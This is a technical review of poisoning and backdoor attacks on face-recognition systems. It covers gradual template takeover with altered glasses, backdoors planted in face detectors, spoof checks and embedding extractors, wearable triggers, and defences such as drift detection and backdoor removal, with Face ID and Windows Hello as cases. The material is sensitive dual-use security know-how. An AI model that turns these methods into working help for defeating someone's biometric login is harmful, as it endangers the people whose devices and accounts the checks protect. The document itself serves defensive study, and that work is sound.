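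Many systems use *template update*, adding newly accepted pictures to the template so that it keeps up with ageing, beards and glasses. A supervised system first requires more proof of identity, such as a PIN. An unsupervised one updates whenever the match is good enough. Some systems set a stricter threshold for updating than for accepting, but *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic) reports that current systems generally use the same threshold for both to keep up with changes in the user's appearance.

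An attacker whose face lies far outside the accepted region can use these updates to shift or extend that region step by step, as with the running average in the previous section. They start with a disguised or artificial face that the system still accepts as the user's, and make each later one a little more like their own. The system will accept their real face once the region includes it.

### The first demonstration

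In their 2012 paper, Biggio and colleagues tried this on a simple face-verification system. The system described each face as an average face plus a weighted mix of standard patterns, and used the weights as the embedding. With this method, called principal component analysis, an attacker can turn any list of weights back into a picture. They can therefore place an attack image at a chosen point in feature space by computing the face for that point. Biggio and colleagues imagined the attacker printing each of these faces on paper and holding it up to the camera.

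Biggio and colleagues photographed 40 people 60 times each with an ordinary webcam, in two sessions about two weeks apart, with different lighting and expressions. For each person, they used ten images to form the template, ten to set the thresholds and 40 for testing. They set the acceptance threshold so that about 1 percent of impostor attempts succeeded. The threshold for updating the template was stricter, and no impostor image reached it.

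The strict threshold was a poor safeguard. For most people, the system never updated on their genuine pictures, so it couldn't adapt to the changes that updating was meant to handle. It still updated on the attack images, because the attacker computed each one to lie exactly at the edge of the permitted region. A threshold like this keeps out chance resemblances but protects much less against an attacker who knows where it is.

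Biggio and colleagues simulated the attack for all 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim. With a fixed memory, where each new picture counts for one tenth of the new centroid, most attacks needed 10 to 20 images to replace the victim's centroid with the attacker's. But the attacker could often be accepted well before that. After 5 attack images, the chance that the system would accept the attacker's real face had risen from about 1 percent to between 10 and 20 percent, depending on the victim. After 10, it was near 50 percent for most victims.

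The victims' own acceptance rate hardly changed over the first 5 images but fell considerably by the tenth, when the system accepted the attacker more often than the rightful user. The system worked poorly for many users even before the attack. It recognised several of them in fewer than half of their attempts, which made it too unreliable for home use.

When the system kept all past pictures, a complete takeover needed far more attack images, as the drift formula predicts, but the false accept rate still rose noticeably after only a few. Starting from 5 enrolment pictures instead of 10 halved the number of attack images needed for about the same effect.

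These results apply to an attacker who knows nearly everything, including the victim's template and both thresholds. Biggio and colleagues also used only attack images during the attack, so no genuine images pulled the centroid back. The strict update threshold would have rejected most genuine images anyway.

### Less knowledge and several templates

Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) relaxed some of these assumptions in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*. They report that the attack can also succeed when the system stores several templates for each person, when it uses other matching methods, and when the attacker knows less about the victim.

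*Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) describes an attacker who doesn't know the stored template but has found a photograph of the victim, perhaps on a social network. The photograph must be similar enough to the template for the system to accept it as an update. The attacker can then submit fake faces that gradually shift the template toward their own face. The illustrated attack used 14 fake faces against a template made from the five latest accepted pictures. An attacker who knew the template needed fewer. In both cases, the attacker's real face had a high chance of being accepted about halfway through the sequence.

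The victim's acceptance rate fell quickly in this example too, because each attack picture replaced one of the victim's own in the average. Roli and colleagues call this a side effect and say that storing several templates per person can reduce it. It is a serious problem for the attacker, because a user who can no longer log in will probably enrol again, which removes the attack pictures from the template.

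Lovisotto and colleagues raise two other objections to this early work. In the 2013 tests, the photograph the attacker was assumed to know was the one closest to the victim's centroid among all the test images, and a real attacker could not identify it. The more basic objection is that if a camera accepts a printed face, the attacker can hold up a printed picture of the victim every time and has no need to poison the template. Template poisoning only makes sense when the attacker can get a few disguised attempts accepted but would rather not depend on the disguise forever.

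### The attack on deep networks

Lovisotto and colleagues designed their 2020 attack for that situation. The attacker has access to the camera and at least one picture of the victim, but can't alter the template or the network and doesn't know which pictures the victim enrolled. An earlier group had shown that glasses with coloured frames can make a recognition network mistake the wearer for someone else. Here the attacker wears several pairs in turn to produce a series of faces between their own and the victim's. The first pair has to move the attacker's embedding close to the victim's. As the template takes in more poisoned images, later pairs can move the embedding less.

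Deep networks make the intermediate faces harder to produce than they were in 2012. The attacker can't simply turn a point in feature space back into a picture, and glasses frames that cover less than a tenth of the image can't move a face to every point in that space. The attacker also doesn't know exactly where the accepted region ends, so they might waste attempts. They estimate the edge by practising on other people's pictures and recording how strongly the glasses must alter a face before the system accepts it. In the tests, the estimate came from ten practice pairs, and the system accepted 79 to 83 percent of the samples chosen using it.

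Lovisotto and colleagues tested three networks, FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, on pictures of 500 people from a public collection. They used 100 of the people to set the thresholds at the equal error rate, which was between 0.9 and 3 percent. They split the other 400 into attackers and victims and drew 1,000 random pairs. Each victim enrolled with ten pictures, and the system added every accepted picture to the template without deleting any.

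They also compared three matchers. A centroid matcher measures the distance to the average of the stored embeddings, and a nearest-sample matcher measures the distance to the closest stored embedding. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the stored samples without any examples of other people. They tested each matcher with all samples weighted equally and with recent samples weighted more.

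An attack counted as successful if the system accepted at least half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the attack succeeded against FaceNet. The count includes rejected attempts.

| Matcher and weighting | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid, equal weights | 1 | 9 | 77 |
| Centroid, recent samples favoured | 6 | 55 | 95 |
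| Nearest sample, equal weights | 40 | 93 | 95 |
| Nearest sample, recent samples favoured | 86 | 97 | 97 |
| Support vector machine, equal weights | 6 | 35 | 81 |
| Support vector machine, recent samples favoured | 10 | 49 | 73 |

The other two networks were no safer. With the centroid matcher and equal weights, ten attempts were enough to take over the template in 85 percent of pairs for VGG16 and 97 percent for ResNet-50.

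A small calculation shows why a nearest-sample matcher can be taken over so quickly. Suppose all ten of the victim's samples lie at 0 on a line, the system accepts anything within a distance of 1, and the attacker's face is at 1.8. If the attacker gets one sample accepted at 1, a nearest-sample matcher then accepts everything up to 2, including the attacker's face. A centroid matcher averages the new sample with the ten old ones, so the centre moves only to about 0.09. The centre must reach 0.8 before the system accepts the attacker's face, which takes 13 samples if each one lies at the edge of the accepted region. Favouring recent samples speeds up the attack on a centroid matcher, much as a short memory does.

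Storing samples separately is useful because a user's images with and without glasses may form two groups whose average resembles neither. In these tests, though, a matcher that accepted a match to any single stored sample did almost nothing to stop the attack after the first or second poison sample.

### Why the rightful user notices little

A user would most likely discover the attack by being locked out. Lovisotto and colleagues report that in the 2013 tests by Biggio and colleagues, the false reject rate rose above 40 percent after five poison samples and above 90 percent after ten. In the 2020 tests, the rate barely changed.

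The two systems differ mainly in what they delete. The 2013 system started with five pictures and discarded old ones as new ones arrived, so the attacker's samples gradually replaced the victim's. The 2020 system started with ten and kept every sample. With a nearest-sample matcher that weights samples equally, adding samples can never cause a new rejection, because the victim's old samples remain and the distance to the nearest sample cannot grow. A centroid does move away from the victim, but in these tests it usually moved close enough for the system to accept the attacker while it still accepted the victim, so the two people shared one template.

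Keeping all past data slows the attack on a centroid, but it also makes a successful attack harder to notice, because the victim is less likely to be locked out and raise the alarm.

Lovisotto and colleagues also measured how often the system accepted people who were neither the attacker nor the victim (the false accept rate) and found only minimal increases, most visible with the support vector machine. Testing a phone with a hundred random faces would therefore probably reveal nothing wrong, just as testing an image classifier on clean images fails to reveal a backdoor.

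### When the attacker doesn't know the network

Companies that make face-recognition products don't usually publish their networks. To test how much this secrecy hinders an attacker, Lovisotto and colleagues computed the glasses on one network and used them against another. For these tests they added a fourth network with the same design as FaceNet but trained on different pictures. After ten attempts, the success rates ranged from 5 to 30 percent and averaged around 15 percent.

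Nearly all the failures came at the start. In 85 percent of pairs, the glasses never produced a face that the target system would accept, so the attacker couldn't begin. Only 2 percent failed because ten samples weren't enough. Not knowing the network therefore seems to matter much less once an attacker has one accepted face.

A rate of 15 percent would still worry a bank, but it probably overstates what a real attacker could achieve. In these tests, Lovisotto and colleagues estimated the edge of the accepted region by practising on the target system's own network and matcher, with no penalty for failed attempts. An attacker who could buy the same model of phone might practise like this to some extent, but one facing a camera at a company entrance couldn't. On the other hand, the researchers didn't use the known methods for making such patterns work on several networks at once, so a more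 determined attacker might do better.

### Detecting samples that point the same way

One defence is to limit how fast a template may move. Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, describes a version called template sanitization. The system stores the centroid from k updates ago. If the current centroid is more than a set distance from the stored one, the system restores the stored one and can alert an administrator. In Russu's example, which has one attacker and one victim, this stopped the attack after four poison samples.

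The limit has to be smaller than the distance an attack covers in k updates. With a memory of five samples and an accepted region of radius r, each attack sample moves the centroid by r/5, so four of them move it by 0.8r. A limit of 0.6r would detect this attack. An attacker who places each sample half as far from the centroid moves the centroid by 0.4r in four updates and stays under the limit, though the takeover needs twice as many samples. Russu acknowledges this weakness and argues that the extra effort still makes the system safer.

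The rule can also penalise honest users. When someone grows a beard, their new pictures gather in a different part of feature space, and the system may treat the change as an attack. Kloft and Laskov proposed a safeguard for network traffic that stops updates when too many genuine samples are rejected. For face recognition, it would need a reserve of pictures known to be genuine, which a phone doesn't normally have, and the 2020 attack caused few false rejections for it to detect.

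Lovisotto and colleagues proposed looking at direction instead of distance. A poison sample has to lie toward the attacker's face, and the attacker's face stays where it is. If c is the user's centroid and x₁ and x₂ are two successive updates, the system computes

cos θ = (c − x₁) · (c − x₂) / (‖c − x₁‖ ‖c − x₂‖)

Gradient matching uses the same cosine to compare the directions of updates. Genuine updates should scatter more than poisoned ones, so their cosine values should be lower. If the value exceeds a threshold, the system removes the suspicious samples from the template.

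To find out how often the detector would wrongly flag honest users, the researchers assembled more than 1.1 million legitimate updates in sequences that might look like drift. In these sequences, the user had a beard, faced to one side, wore glasses, or appeared only at ages within a three-year span. Overall, the detector's equal error rate was 7.7 percent for FaceNet, 7.9 percent for ResNet-50 and 5.4 percent for VGG16. It rose to between 11 and 15 percent when users wore glasses. Sunglasses in particular shifted everyone's embedding in a predictable way, perhaps because they were rare in the networks' training pictures.

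With the threshold at the equal error rate, the detector caught more than 99 percent of attacks on the centroid matcher at the second injection attempt. At that point the system accepted fewer than 6 percent of the attacker's undisguised pictures. However, the detector would also have flagged about one in 13 legitimate pairs of updates. If the system drops those updates without involving the user, the main effect is slower adaptation to changes such as new sunglasses, but people will switch it off if it demands a new enrolment each time.

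Lovisotto and colleagues say that the detector performed similarly with the other matchers. But it needs two samples to compare, and a single sample was enough for the attack to succeed in 38 to 61 percent of cases against the nearest-sample matcher with equal weights. Later visits might still expose the attacker, because each time the system accepts their real face, it adds another sample from the same direction.

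The poison samples in these tests also came one after another. A phone's owner may unlock it dozens of times between an attacker's visits, so two successive updates will rarely both be poison. A system could instead compare each update with many earlier ones, but this would create more chances for a false alarm. The high detection rate therefore applies to an attacker who submits samples in quick succession, but someone who shares a home or an office with the victim can spread them out over time.

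### From altered pictures to real cameras

In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto and colleagues added the glasses to existing photographs by computer rather than having attackers wear them in front of a camera. They accounted for some of the difficulties of a real attack, for example by computing each pair of frames on up to 50 photographs of the attacker and preferring colours that a printer can reproduce. But they note that poisoning demands more precise control than an ordinary disguise, because the distance of each sample from the template affects the outcome. Light, head angle and the printing of the frames could all change that distance.

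The networks in the tests worked on ordinary colour photographs, but some products use other information. Apple trained the networks behind Face ID, its face-recognition system for phones, on infrared and depth images, and uses a separate network to detect photographs and masks. The cameras for Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, work in near-infrared light, where a printed photograph or a picture on a screen does not show up as it does in colour. A coloured pattern may look quite different in that light, or vanish. Lovisotto and colleagues didn't test depth sensing or liveness checks, which are meant to confirm that a living person is present. Their success rates are evidence about the matching and updating steps, not about how often a stranger could take over an actual phone.

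The word "injection" can be confusing here because Lovisotto and colleagues use it for getting a poison sample into a template by showing it to the camera. In biometric security, an *injection attack* usually means replacing the camera feed, so that the matching software receives images the camera never took. The attacker might connect a device that imitates a camera or tamper with the software that delivers the pictures. This would give them control over every pixel, but it would also make poisoning largely pointless, as Lovisotto and colleagues remark, because they could send a picture of the victim at every login.

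Defenses against injection attacks therefore protect the route from the camera to the matcher. Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication* mentions July 2021 security updates for Windows Hello cameras and describes a setting that blocks external cameras. In a stricter mode called Enhanced Sign-in Security, a protected program generates the face templates in an isolated part of the computer's memory, and the templates are encrypted when not in use. None of these measures would stop a person wearing altered glasses in front of the genuine camera, because the camera would be sending authentic images.

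### Update rules in phones and laptops

Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two ways in which Face ID adds to its stored data. After a successful match, it may keep the new representation of the face for a limited number of further matches if the quality is good enough. If a match fails but is close enough to pass a second threshold, and the user enters the passcode immediately afterwards, Face ID captures the rejected face again and adds the new capture to the enrolled data. It deletes this addition after a limited number of matches, or earlier if the user stops matching against it or resets Face ID.

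The rule has changed little since 2017, when the iPhone X became the first phone with Face ID. Apple's *FaceID Security Guide* from that year already included the time limits. In their 2020 experiments, Lovisotto and colleagues used a system that kept every accepted picture forever, and they describe it as similar to Face ID. Both systems update without asking the user, but under Apple's rule a poison sample expires. An attacker might renew it by unlocking the phone regularly, but one who planted a few samples and came back a year later would probably find them gone. The data from enrolment stay in place, so the owner should be able to log in throughout.

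Apple doesn't publish the thresholds or the number of matches after which it deletes an addition. It also doesn't explain whether one temporary addition can help the next face qualify. If every new face must resemble the original enrolment data, an attacker can move at most one step away from that data. If new faces may also match earlier additions, the attacker can take several small steps, but has to finish before the earliest additions are deleted.

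An attacker also has few chances to fail, because Apple requires the passcode after five unsuccessful biometric attempts. An attacker who knows the network and can predict which faces will pass might stay within that limit. In the 2020 tests, attackers without that knowledge usually failed to get even a first sample accepted, so the limit would often end their attack.

According to Apple, its fingerprint reader, Touch ID, also expands its stored map of a finger with each use as it identifies more overlapping parts of the print. In principle, an attacker could exploit this in a similar way, but they would have to present a fake print that overlaps with the real one, and the experiments described here all used faces.

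Windows Hello leaves more to the user. At enrolment it stores one or more representations of the face, and it later accepts a new one as a match if it crosses a learned threshold. If the camera has trouble recognising someone, Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips* recommends "Improve recognition", which the user starts in the settings to add another face template. Lovisotto and colleagues classify Windows Hello as a supervised system because it asks for a PIN or password before it updates the template. Microsoft's two support documents neither describe automatic updates nor rule them out. If every update requires the PIN or password, a stranger can't poison the template just by looking into the camera, and anyone who has it can sign in without poisoning the template.

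Microsoft gives a false accept rate of less than 1 in 100,000 for Windows Hello. This is the chance that the system will mistake a random person for the user, so a thief who finds a laptop is unlikely to unlock it with their own face. The rate doesn't measure resistance to a prepared disguise or to changes in the template.

### Relatives who unlocked an iPhone X

In November 2017, days after the iPhone X went on sale, several families reported that a relative could unlock the owner's phone. These reports are the closest this part of the literature comes to template poisoning outside a laboratory, though nobody involved was attempting an attack.

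Quartz (2017) reported on two brothers, five years apart, who posted a video in which both unlocked the same phone. According to iMore's *No, siblings aren't 'fooling' Face ID* (2017), a follow-up video explained that the phone had first rejected the second brother, who then entered the passcode. BGR's *Video Of Face ID Failing To Tell Brothers Apart Is Actually Misleading* adds that he did this many times. This fits Apple's rule for near misses well. If the brothers looked enough alike for the failed match to pass the second threshold, each passcode entry led the phone to treat the rejected face as the owner's.

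According to Apple, Face ID recalibrates to an unfamiliar face after a passcode unlock only if that face first came close to matching. Some accounts omit this condition. *Mom's iPhone X unlocked via FaceID by son* (2017), for example, says that Face ID recalibrates each time someone unlocks the phone with a PIN. Under Apple's rule, an unrelated flatmate who knows the passcode would usually not change the stored template. A sibling has an advantage because every version of the attack gets easier the closer the attacker's face is to the owner's in feature space.

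The brothers' case is less alarming than it looked on video because, as iMore points out, a person with the passcode already has full access to the phone. The learned face would matter mainly if it still worked after the owner changed the passcode to keep that person out.

The other widely reported case involved a ten-year-old boy and his mother. *Mom’s iPhone X Unlocked by 10-Year-Old’s Face* (Korosec, 2017) and several other news reports relayed the family's account that the boy unlocked his mother's phone with a glance just after his parents had finished setting up their phones. Template drift can't explain this, because no updates had yet brought the template closer to his face. The family also said that he didn't know the PIN. The simplest explanation is an ordinary false accept, helped by the family resemblance and perhaps by poor light during enrolment. As 9to5Mac noted, Apple had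 warned that false matches were more likely for siblings, twins and children under 13.

Drift may have played a part afterwards. Each time the phone accepted the boy, it could store his face as a temporary addition and so recognise him more easily the next time, and 9to5Mac suggested that Face ID might have trained itself on him. A reset deletes these additions, so the result of his mother's re-enrolment should help to show whether drift was involved, but the reports disagree about it. MacRumors (2017) wrote that the boy could no longer get in after she re-registered her face, while The Next Web's *10-year-old unlocks his mum’s iPhone with Face ID* (2017) wrote that he still could. Even if the new enrolment did lock him out, the cause may have been the good light in which she reportedly repeated the set-up. Without a record of what the phone stored, an update is the likely cause in only one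 of the two cases, that of the brothers, who needed the passcode to bring it about.

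## Can the network behind a face-recognition system be poisoned?

Template takeover changes one user's stored record and leaves the system's networks unchanged. An attacker who poisons the networks has to act before the product ships, but every device that runs them then has the same flaw.

A modern system usually runs three networks in turn. The *face detector* finds faces in a camera picture and marks points such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. An ordinary program uses those points to crop and straighten each face. The *spoof check* decides whether the face belongs to a living person or is a printed photograph or a picture on a screen. Finally, the *extractor* turns the face into an embedding, which the system compares with the stored template.

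The attacker's gain depends on which network they corrupt. A corrupted detector can detect a face where there is none, or pass on a misaligned face image that causes errors in the other two networks. A corrupted spoof check could let the attacker in with a photograph of the victim. A corrupted extractor can make two different people match.

### Fake faces and crooked faces

In *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) planted two kinds of backdoor in a common type of face detector. The detector outputs 15 numbers for each of 16,800 candidate regions in a picture. Four are the position and size of a box, one is the confidence that the box contains a face, and ten are the coordinates of five landmarks (the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth).

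For the first attack, the researchers pasted a patterned square into training pictures and labeled it as a face. The detector learned to report a face wherever the pattern appeared. For the second, they put a trigger on real faces and rotated the annotated landmarks by 30 degrees. When a face carries the trigger, the straightening program turns it the wrong way, and the later networks receive an image unlike those in their training data.

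With 5 percent of the training images poisoned, the best versions of the attacks succeeded 92 to 99 percent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary faces stayed within half a percentage point of normal. The landmark attack counted as successful if the predicted points were only closer to the false positions than to the true ones. With 1 percent of the images poisoned, the fake-face attack still worked in some settings, but the landmark attack failed in all settings except one, where it succeeded 58.1 percent of the time.

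The fake-face trigger worked consistently when printed on paper and held in front of a camera. The landmark trigger was less reliable, and the detected points flickered between the true and false positions.

Le Roux and colleagues suggest protecting against these attacks by comparing the results with those of a second, independent detector and by checking that the eyes are above the nose and the mouth below it. They don't report testing either idea. The position check should catch another of their attacks, which swaps the left eye with the left corner of the mouth, but it could easily miss the rotation. For example, if the eyes are 4 units above the nose and 3 units to either side, a 30-degree turn around the nose still leaves one eye about 5 units above it and the other about 2.

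### Teaching the spoof check to accept a fake

*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, September 2025) describes a way to poison a spoof check without false labels. The attacker chooses one fake, such as a particular face shown on a screen, as the trigger. A separate network hides features of that fake in photographs of live faces, with changes that are hard to see. The altered photographs replace some of the ordinary live ones in the training data and keep the label "live". The spoof check learns to treat the hidden features as signs of a living person, so it may later accept the chosen fake.

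They tested the attack on two public video collections, SiW (165 people) and OULU-NPU (55 people), and against two detection methods, STDN and PatchNet. The table gives the best results for their own way of hiding the features. The error is the average of the share of fakes accepted and the share of live faces rejected.

| Collection and method | Poisoning rate, % | Error before, % | Error after, % | Attack success, % |
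|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiW, STDN | 50 | 12.68 | 19.06 | 100 |
| SiW, PatchNet | 60 | 2.56 | 1.98 | 100 |
| OULU-NPU, PatchNet | 80 | 8.37 | 8.00 | 43.33 |

These poisoning rates are very high. They are probably shares of the live images, the only ones the attack replaces, rather than of the whole training set, but an attacker who can replace half of the live images nearly controls the collection. Iwamatsu and colleagues write that the error hardly changed in the first case, although their table shows a rise of more than 6 percentage points. In another SiW test, the attack on STDN could not become more effective without reducing ordinary accuracy.

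False labels make poisoning much easier. In *SoK*, a study of complete face-recognition systems, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) put triggers on pictures of fakes and changed their labels to "live". At a poisoning rate of 10 percent, two spoof checks accepted at least 99.9 percent of the fakes with the trigger.

### From known people to strangers

In the best-known backdoor attack on face recognition, Chen and colleagues (2017) added a few poison images to a classifier's training data so that it would identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) uses this attack as its model. The sunglasses need no special pattern, unlike the computed frames in the template attack, because the classifier has learned to respond to them.

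The attack requires a classifier with an output for each person it recognises. That is practical for an office with a fixed staff, but adding an employee requires more training. Most products instead have to verify people who were not in the training data, a task called open-set recognition. The developer trains the extractor on thousands of strangers, then discards the layer that identifies them and uses the embeddings. A poison label such as "Alice" then has no output to activate, and the victim may not enrol until years later. The attacker therefore has to change the distances between different faces in feature space.

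*Machine Learning 102* (Schorn, 2023), a demonstration for the security company NCC Group, shows a simple form of the problem. Its system compares a badge photograph with a new camera picture, much like a check that the US Transportation Security Administration was then testing at the Detroit and Atlanta airports. A Siamese network runs both pictures through identical layers and decides whether they show the same person.

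Such a network learns from pairs of pictures labelled "same" or "different". An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding pairs that show two different people, with a trigger in the camera picture and the label "same". The network can then fit all the training data by comparing the faces when there is no trigger and answering "same" when there is one. Schorn's system is a proof of concept and gives no evidence that anyone could have poisoned the airport system.

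*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) describes an attack in which the attacker's own face is the trigger. The network learns to match it with anyone's face, including those of people who enrol after the attack. In the experiments, the attacker poisoned 1 to 3 percent of the training pairs, but was assumed to have full control of the training.

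### Why a master key is hard to make

The master key worked on a Siamese network. Many current extractors use large-margin training, which pushes different people's embeddings far apart, and compare embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. In *SoK*, Le Roux and colleagues tried to give five such extractors a trigger that would match many ordinary users. No attempt had a success rate above 15.2 percent, and the highest rates came from the networks that had trained least successfully.

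Geometry helps to explain this. Suppose the embeddings of several people are all at right angles to one another. The squares of their cosines with any single embedding then add up to at most 1. If the system accepts a cosine of 0.3 or more, each match adds at least 0.09 to that sum, so one embedding can match at most 11 of these people, however many have enrolled. Real embeddings are not exactly at right angles, so 11 is only a guide. The limit need not apply to a Siamese network whose final comparison is a trained network, because that comparison can be trained to output "same" whatever the distance.

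An easier aim is to make all faces with the trigger match one another. The poisoned extractor then only has to map those faces to a single region of feature space reserved for them. The attacker needs an insider as an accomplice, who enrols while wearing the trigger. Anyone wearing the same trigger can then log in as the insider. Researchers call this an all-to-one attack.

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, planted this kind of backdoor using a new loss function, so their attacker had to change the training program as well as the data. Le Roux and colleagues found that poisoned data alone was enough. They put a trigger on random training faces and labelled all of them as one person. The extractor learned to map these images to one region, and that region remained after the developer removed the layer that assigns names.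 At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, the attack's success rate was at or close to 100 percent.

The attack also worked with far fewer poison images. With one extractor and a small patch as the trigger, a poisoning rate of 0.05 percent, or 500 images in a million, made at least 99.5 percent of the pairs match on each of seven test collections. At 0.01 percent, or 100 images in a million, the success rate fell to between 0.4 and 4.2 percent. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting. Each training step used 1,024 images, so at the lower rate only about one step in ten included a poison image.

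### Does a backdoor survive the other networks?

A backdoor that succeeds every time in one network may still fail in a complete system. A detector may miss a face with a strange pattern on it, or the spoof check may reject it. To measure this, Le Roux and colleagues tested 15 kinds of attack on 20 combinations of detector, spoof check and extractor. They multiply three rates:

survival rate = share of faces detected × share accepted as live × share of pairs matched

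Each pair is an enrolled insider and an attacker, two different people with the same trigger. The table gives the results for one combination, in percent. The patches are small squares, and the "sine wave" is a pattern of faint stripes mixed into the image at 30 percent strength.

| Poisoned network and trigger | Detected | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, rotated landmarks, sine wave | 97.4 | 97.6 | 98.3 | 93.4 |
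| Detector, fake face, sine wave | 99.9 | 72.7 | 98.8 | 71.8 |
| Detector, fake face, patch | 99.9 | 58.3 | 99.7 | 58.1 |
| Spoof check, sine wave | 94.2 | 97.7 | 89.6 | 82.5 |
| Spoof check, glasses | 97.0 | 86.6 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Spoof check, patch | 99.3 | 43.3 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Extractor, sine wave | 94.2 | 79.4 | 95.3 | 71.3 |
| Extractor, patch | 99.0 | 20.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 |
| None, computed mask | 97.6 | 24.9 | 97.1 | 23.6 |

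Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a single backdoor is enough to hijack a whole system. The table supports this for some triggers, but it also shows how much an unpoisoned network can stop. The patch fooled the poisoned extractor almost every time, yet the clean spoof check let through only a fifth of the faces that carried it. That same check accepts about 96 percent of ordinary live faces. (*SoK* lists the 96 percent as a rejection rate, but the group's detector paper gives a rejection rate of 4 percent for what appears to be the same set-up.)

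The study doesn't compare its high success rates for the sine wave with those for a system that has no backdoor. In the test that poisoned only the spoof check, the clean extractor still matched 89.6 percent of pairs of different people with the stripes on their faces. The stripes seem to obscure the differences between faces. Multiplying that figure by the detection and acceptance rates from the poisoned-extractor test gives a success rate of about 67 percent (0.942 × 0.794 × 0.896) for a system with no backdoor. With the poisoned extractor, the rate was only slightly higher, at 71.3 percent. The estimate is rough because the 89.6 percent comes from pictures of fakes and the other rates come from live faces, but most of the attack's success probably has little to do with poisoning.

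The survival rate also understates how useful a poisoned spoof check is to an attacker. In the patch test, the attack succeeded only if the system mistook one person for another, which the clean extractor almost never did. An attacker with a photograph of the victim needs neither that mistake nor an accomplice. If they add the patch to the photograph, the spoof check may accept it as live, and the extractor then only has to recognise the victim correctly.

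In the fake-face attack, the insider enrols with a printed square in place of a face, and the attacker later presents the same square. Le Roux and colleagues measured a survival rate above 95 percent with printed triggers and a real camera. But a clerk who supervised the enrolment or glanced at the stored picture would see the square.

They also added a network that rejects poor-quality face images, and the survival rate of the extractor patch was 51.3 percent instead of 19.8. The added network can't explain the increase, so the two tests must have differed in some other way. It removed fewer than 10 percent of the faces, which could raise the spoof check's acceptance rate from 20.5 to at most about 23 percent, but the reported rate is 59.4.

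### Triggers a person can wear

An attacker at a real camera needs a trigger that looks ordinary and works in changing light. *Trembling triggers* notes that earlier studies used the same trigger in training and recognition, although an attack's success in practice depends on how the network responds to an approximate copy of it.

Le Roux and colleagues tested this with a beige sticky note. They photographed the note from different angles, pasted the 20 pictures onto training faces and used them to poison an extractor. In digital tests, the extractor then matched every pair of faces with the note. For the physical test, they photographed ten people holding the note on nine occasions over two days. The whole system accepted about 70 percent of the pairs from the same day, but only about 20 percent of the pairs from different days. The 20 percent figure is more relevant because an insider normally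 enrols well before the attacker arrives. The trigger failed when a hand covered two sides of the note or when the note had a large circle drawn on it.

*MakeupAttack* (2024) uses a style of make-up as the trigger because people readily notice small unnatural changes to a face. The attacker must be able to poison the training data and query the model, but doesn't need to know the model's internal details.

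Raj and colleagues developed a way for defenders to search for wearable triggers. They trained classifiers with backdoors for 50 accessories, including sunglasses, hats and false moustaches. Their program first computes a rough pattern that shifts the classifier's output for clean faces toward one person. It then searches a collection of accessory pictures for objects that resemble the pattern and tries them on clean faces. The right type and colour of accessory was among the first five suggestions in 74 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent for trying every object in many positions. When the trigger was a combination of two accessories, the figure fell to 20 percent.

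The method is less useful for deciding whether a network has a backdoor. At one threshold, it flagged 94 percent of poisoned networks but also half of the clean ones, in a test with only ten of each. Raj and colleagues suggest that these false alarms reveal accidental associations between accessories and people, but a developer would still have to investigate them. The tests used classifiers of known people and accessories pasted on by computer, so they don't cover make-up, open-set extractors or real cameras.

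In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) address make-up. Five vision-language models, which process images and text together, check each picture for a trigger, and a majority vote decides whether it contains one. A program then adds small amounts of noise to the suspicious pictures to cancel the trigger's effect. Wahida and colleagues report that the system detected and corrected 100 percent of the poison images in tests on three benchmark collections.

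A majority vote helps most when the models make different mistakes. If each model independently missed 10 percent of the triggers, at least three would miss the same trigger only about 0.9 percent of the time. Models with similar training may well miss the same subtle make-up, and the vote would add little. Wahida and colleagues designed the system for clean-label attacks and for identifying one person among many, so the 100 percent figure doesn't apply to attacks that use false labels or to a phone that checks for a single owner. The paper is inconsistent about the labels, because its illustration of the make-up attack shows one man's pictures under another man's name.

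### Removing a backdoor from a face network

Retraining on clean images can work well against a backdoor when a classifier has few pictures of each person, because with so little data the network easily forgets what it learned. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) reports a test on 500 people with 14 images each. Ordinary retraining cut the success rate of a patch backdoor from 83 percent to 3 percent, and a method that also removes parts of the network cut it to 11 percent. The paper is mainly about Venom, an attack that helps backdoors survive such treatment.

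For open-set extractors, Le Roux and colleagues propose removing the poison during training. They noticed that a network learns a simple trigger faster than it learns real faces. Every 500 training steps, their program therefore deletes the pictures of the person the network recognises best, until it has removed ten people. In tests on five extractor designs, the backdoor was gone by step 3,000 and accuracy was about normal. The method can also delete the pictures of up to ten innocent people from a collection of thousands.

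The method relies on all the poisoned images having the same label and on the network being trained from scratch. An attacker could try to spread the poisoned images over more than ten names, or choose a trigger that the network learns slowly.

*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) describes a way to check a finished extractor for backdoors. The check converts one network's embedding into the feature space of a second network and tests whether the two disagree. Le Roux and colleagues say that at least one of the networks must be known to be clean, but the 2024 paper reports that the check can work even if both have backdoors. The check was designed to catch attacks that make one particular person match another, and Le Roux and colleagues only suppose that it would also work against the all-to-one attack.

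### Outsiders, suppliers and insiders

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls backdoors that require altered training data "far from feasible" because attackers often know nothing about the target system. It proposes the computed mask in the last row of the survival table. An insider enrols while wearing the mask, and others can then use it to log in as the insider. This requires no poisoning, and the mask's survival rate was 23.6 percent, slightly better than the 19.8 percent for the patch in a poisoned extractor. An attacker with a willing insider would therefore gain little from poisoning the extractor with such a patch.

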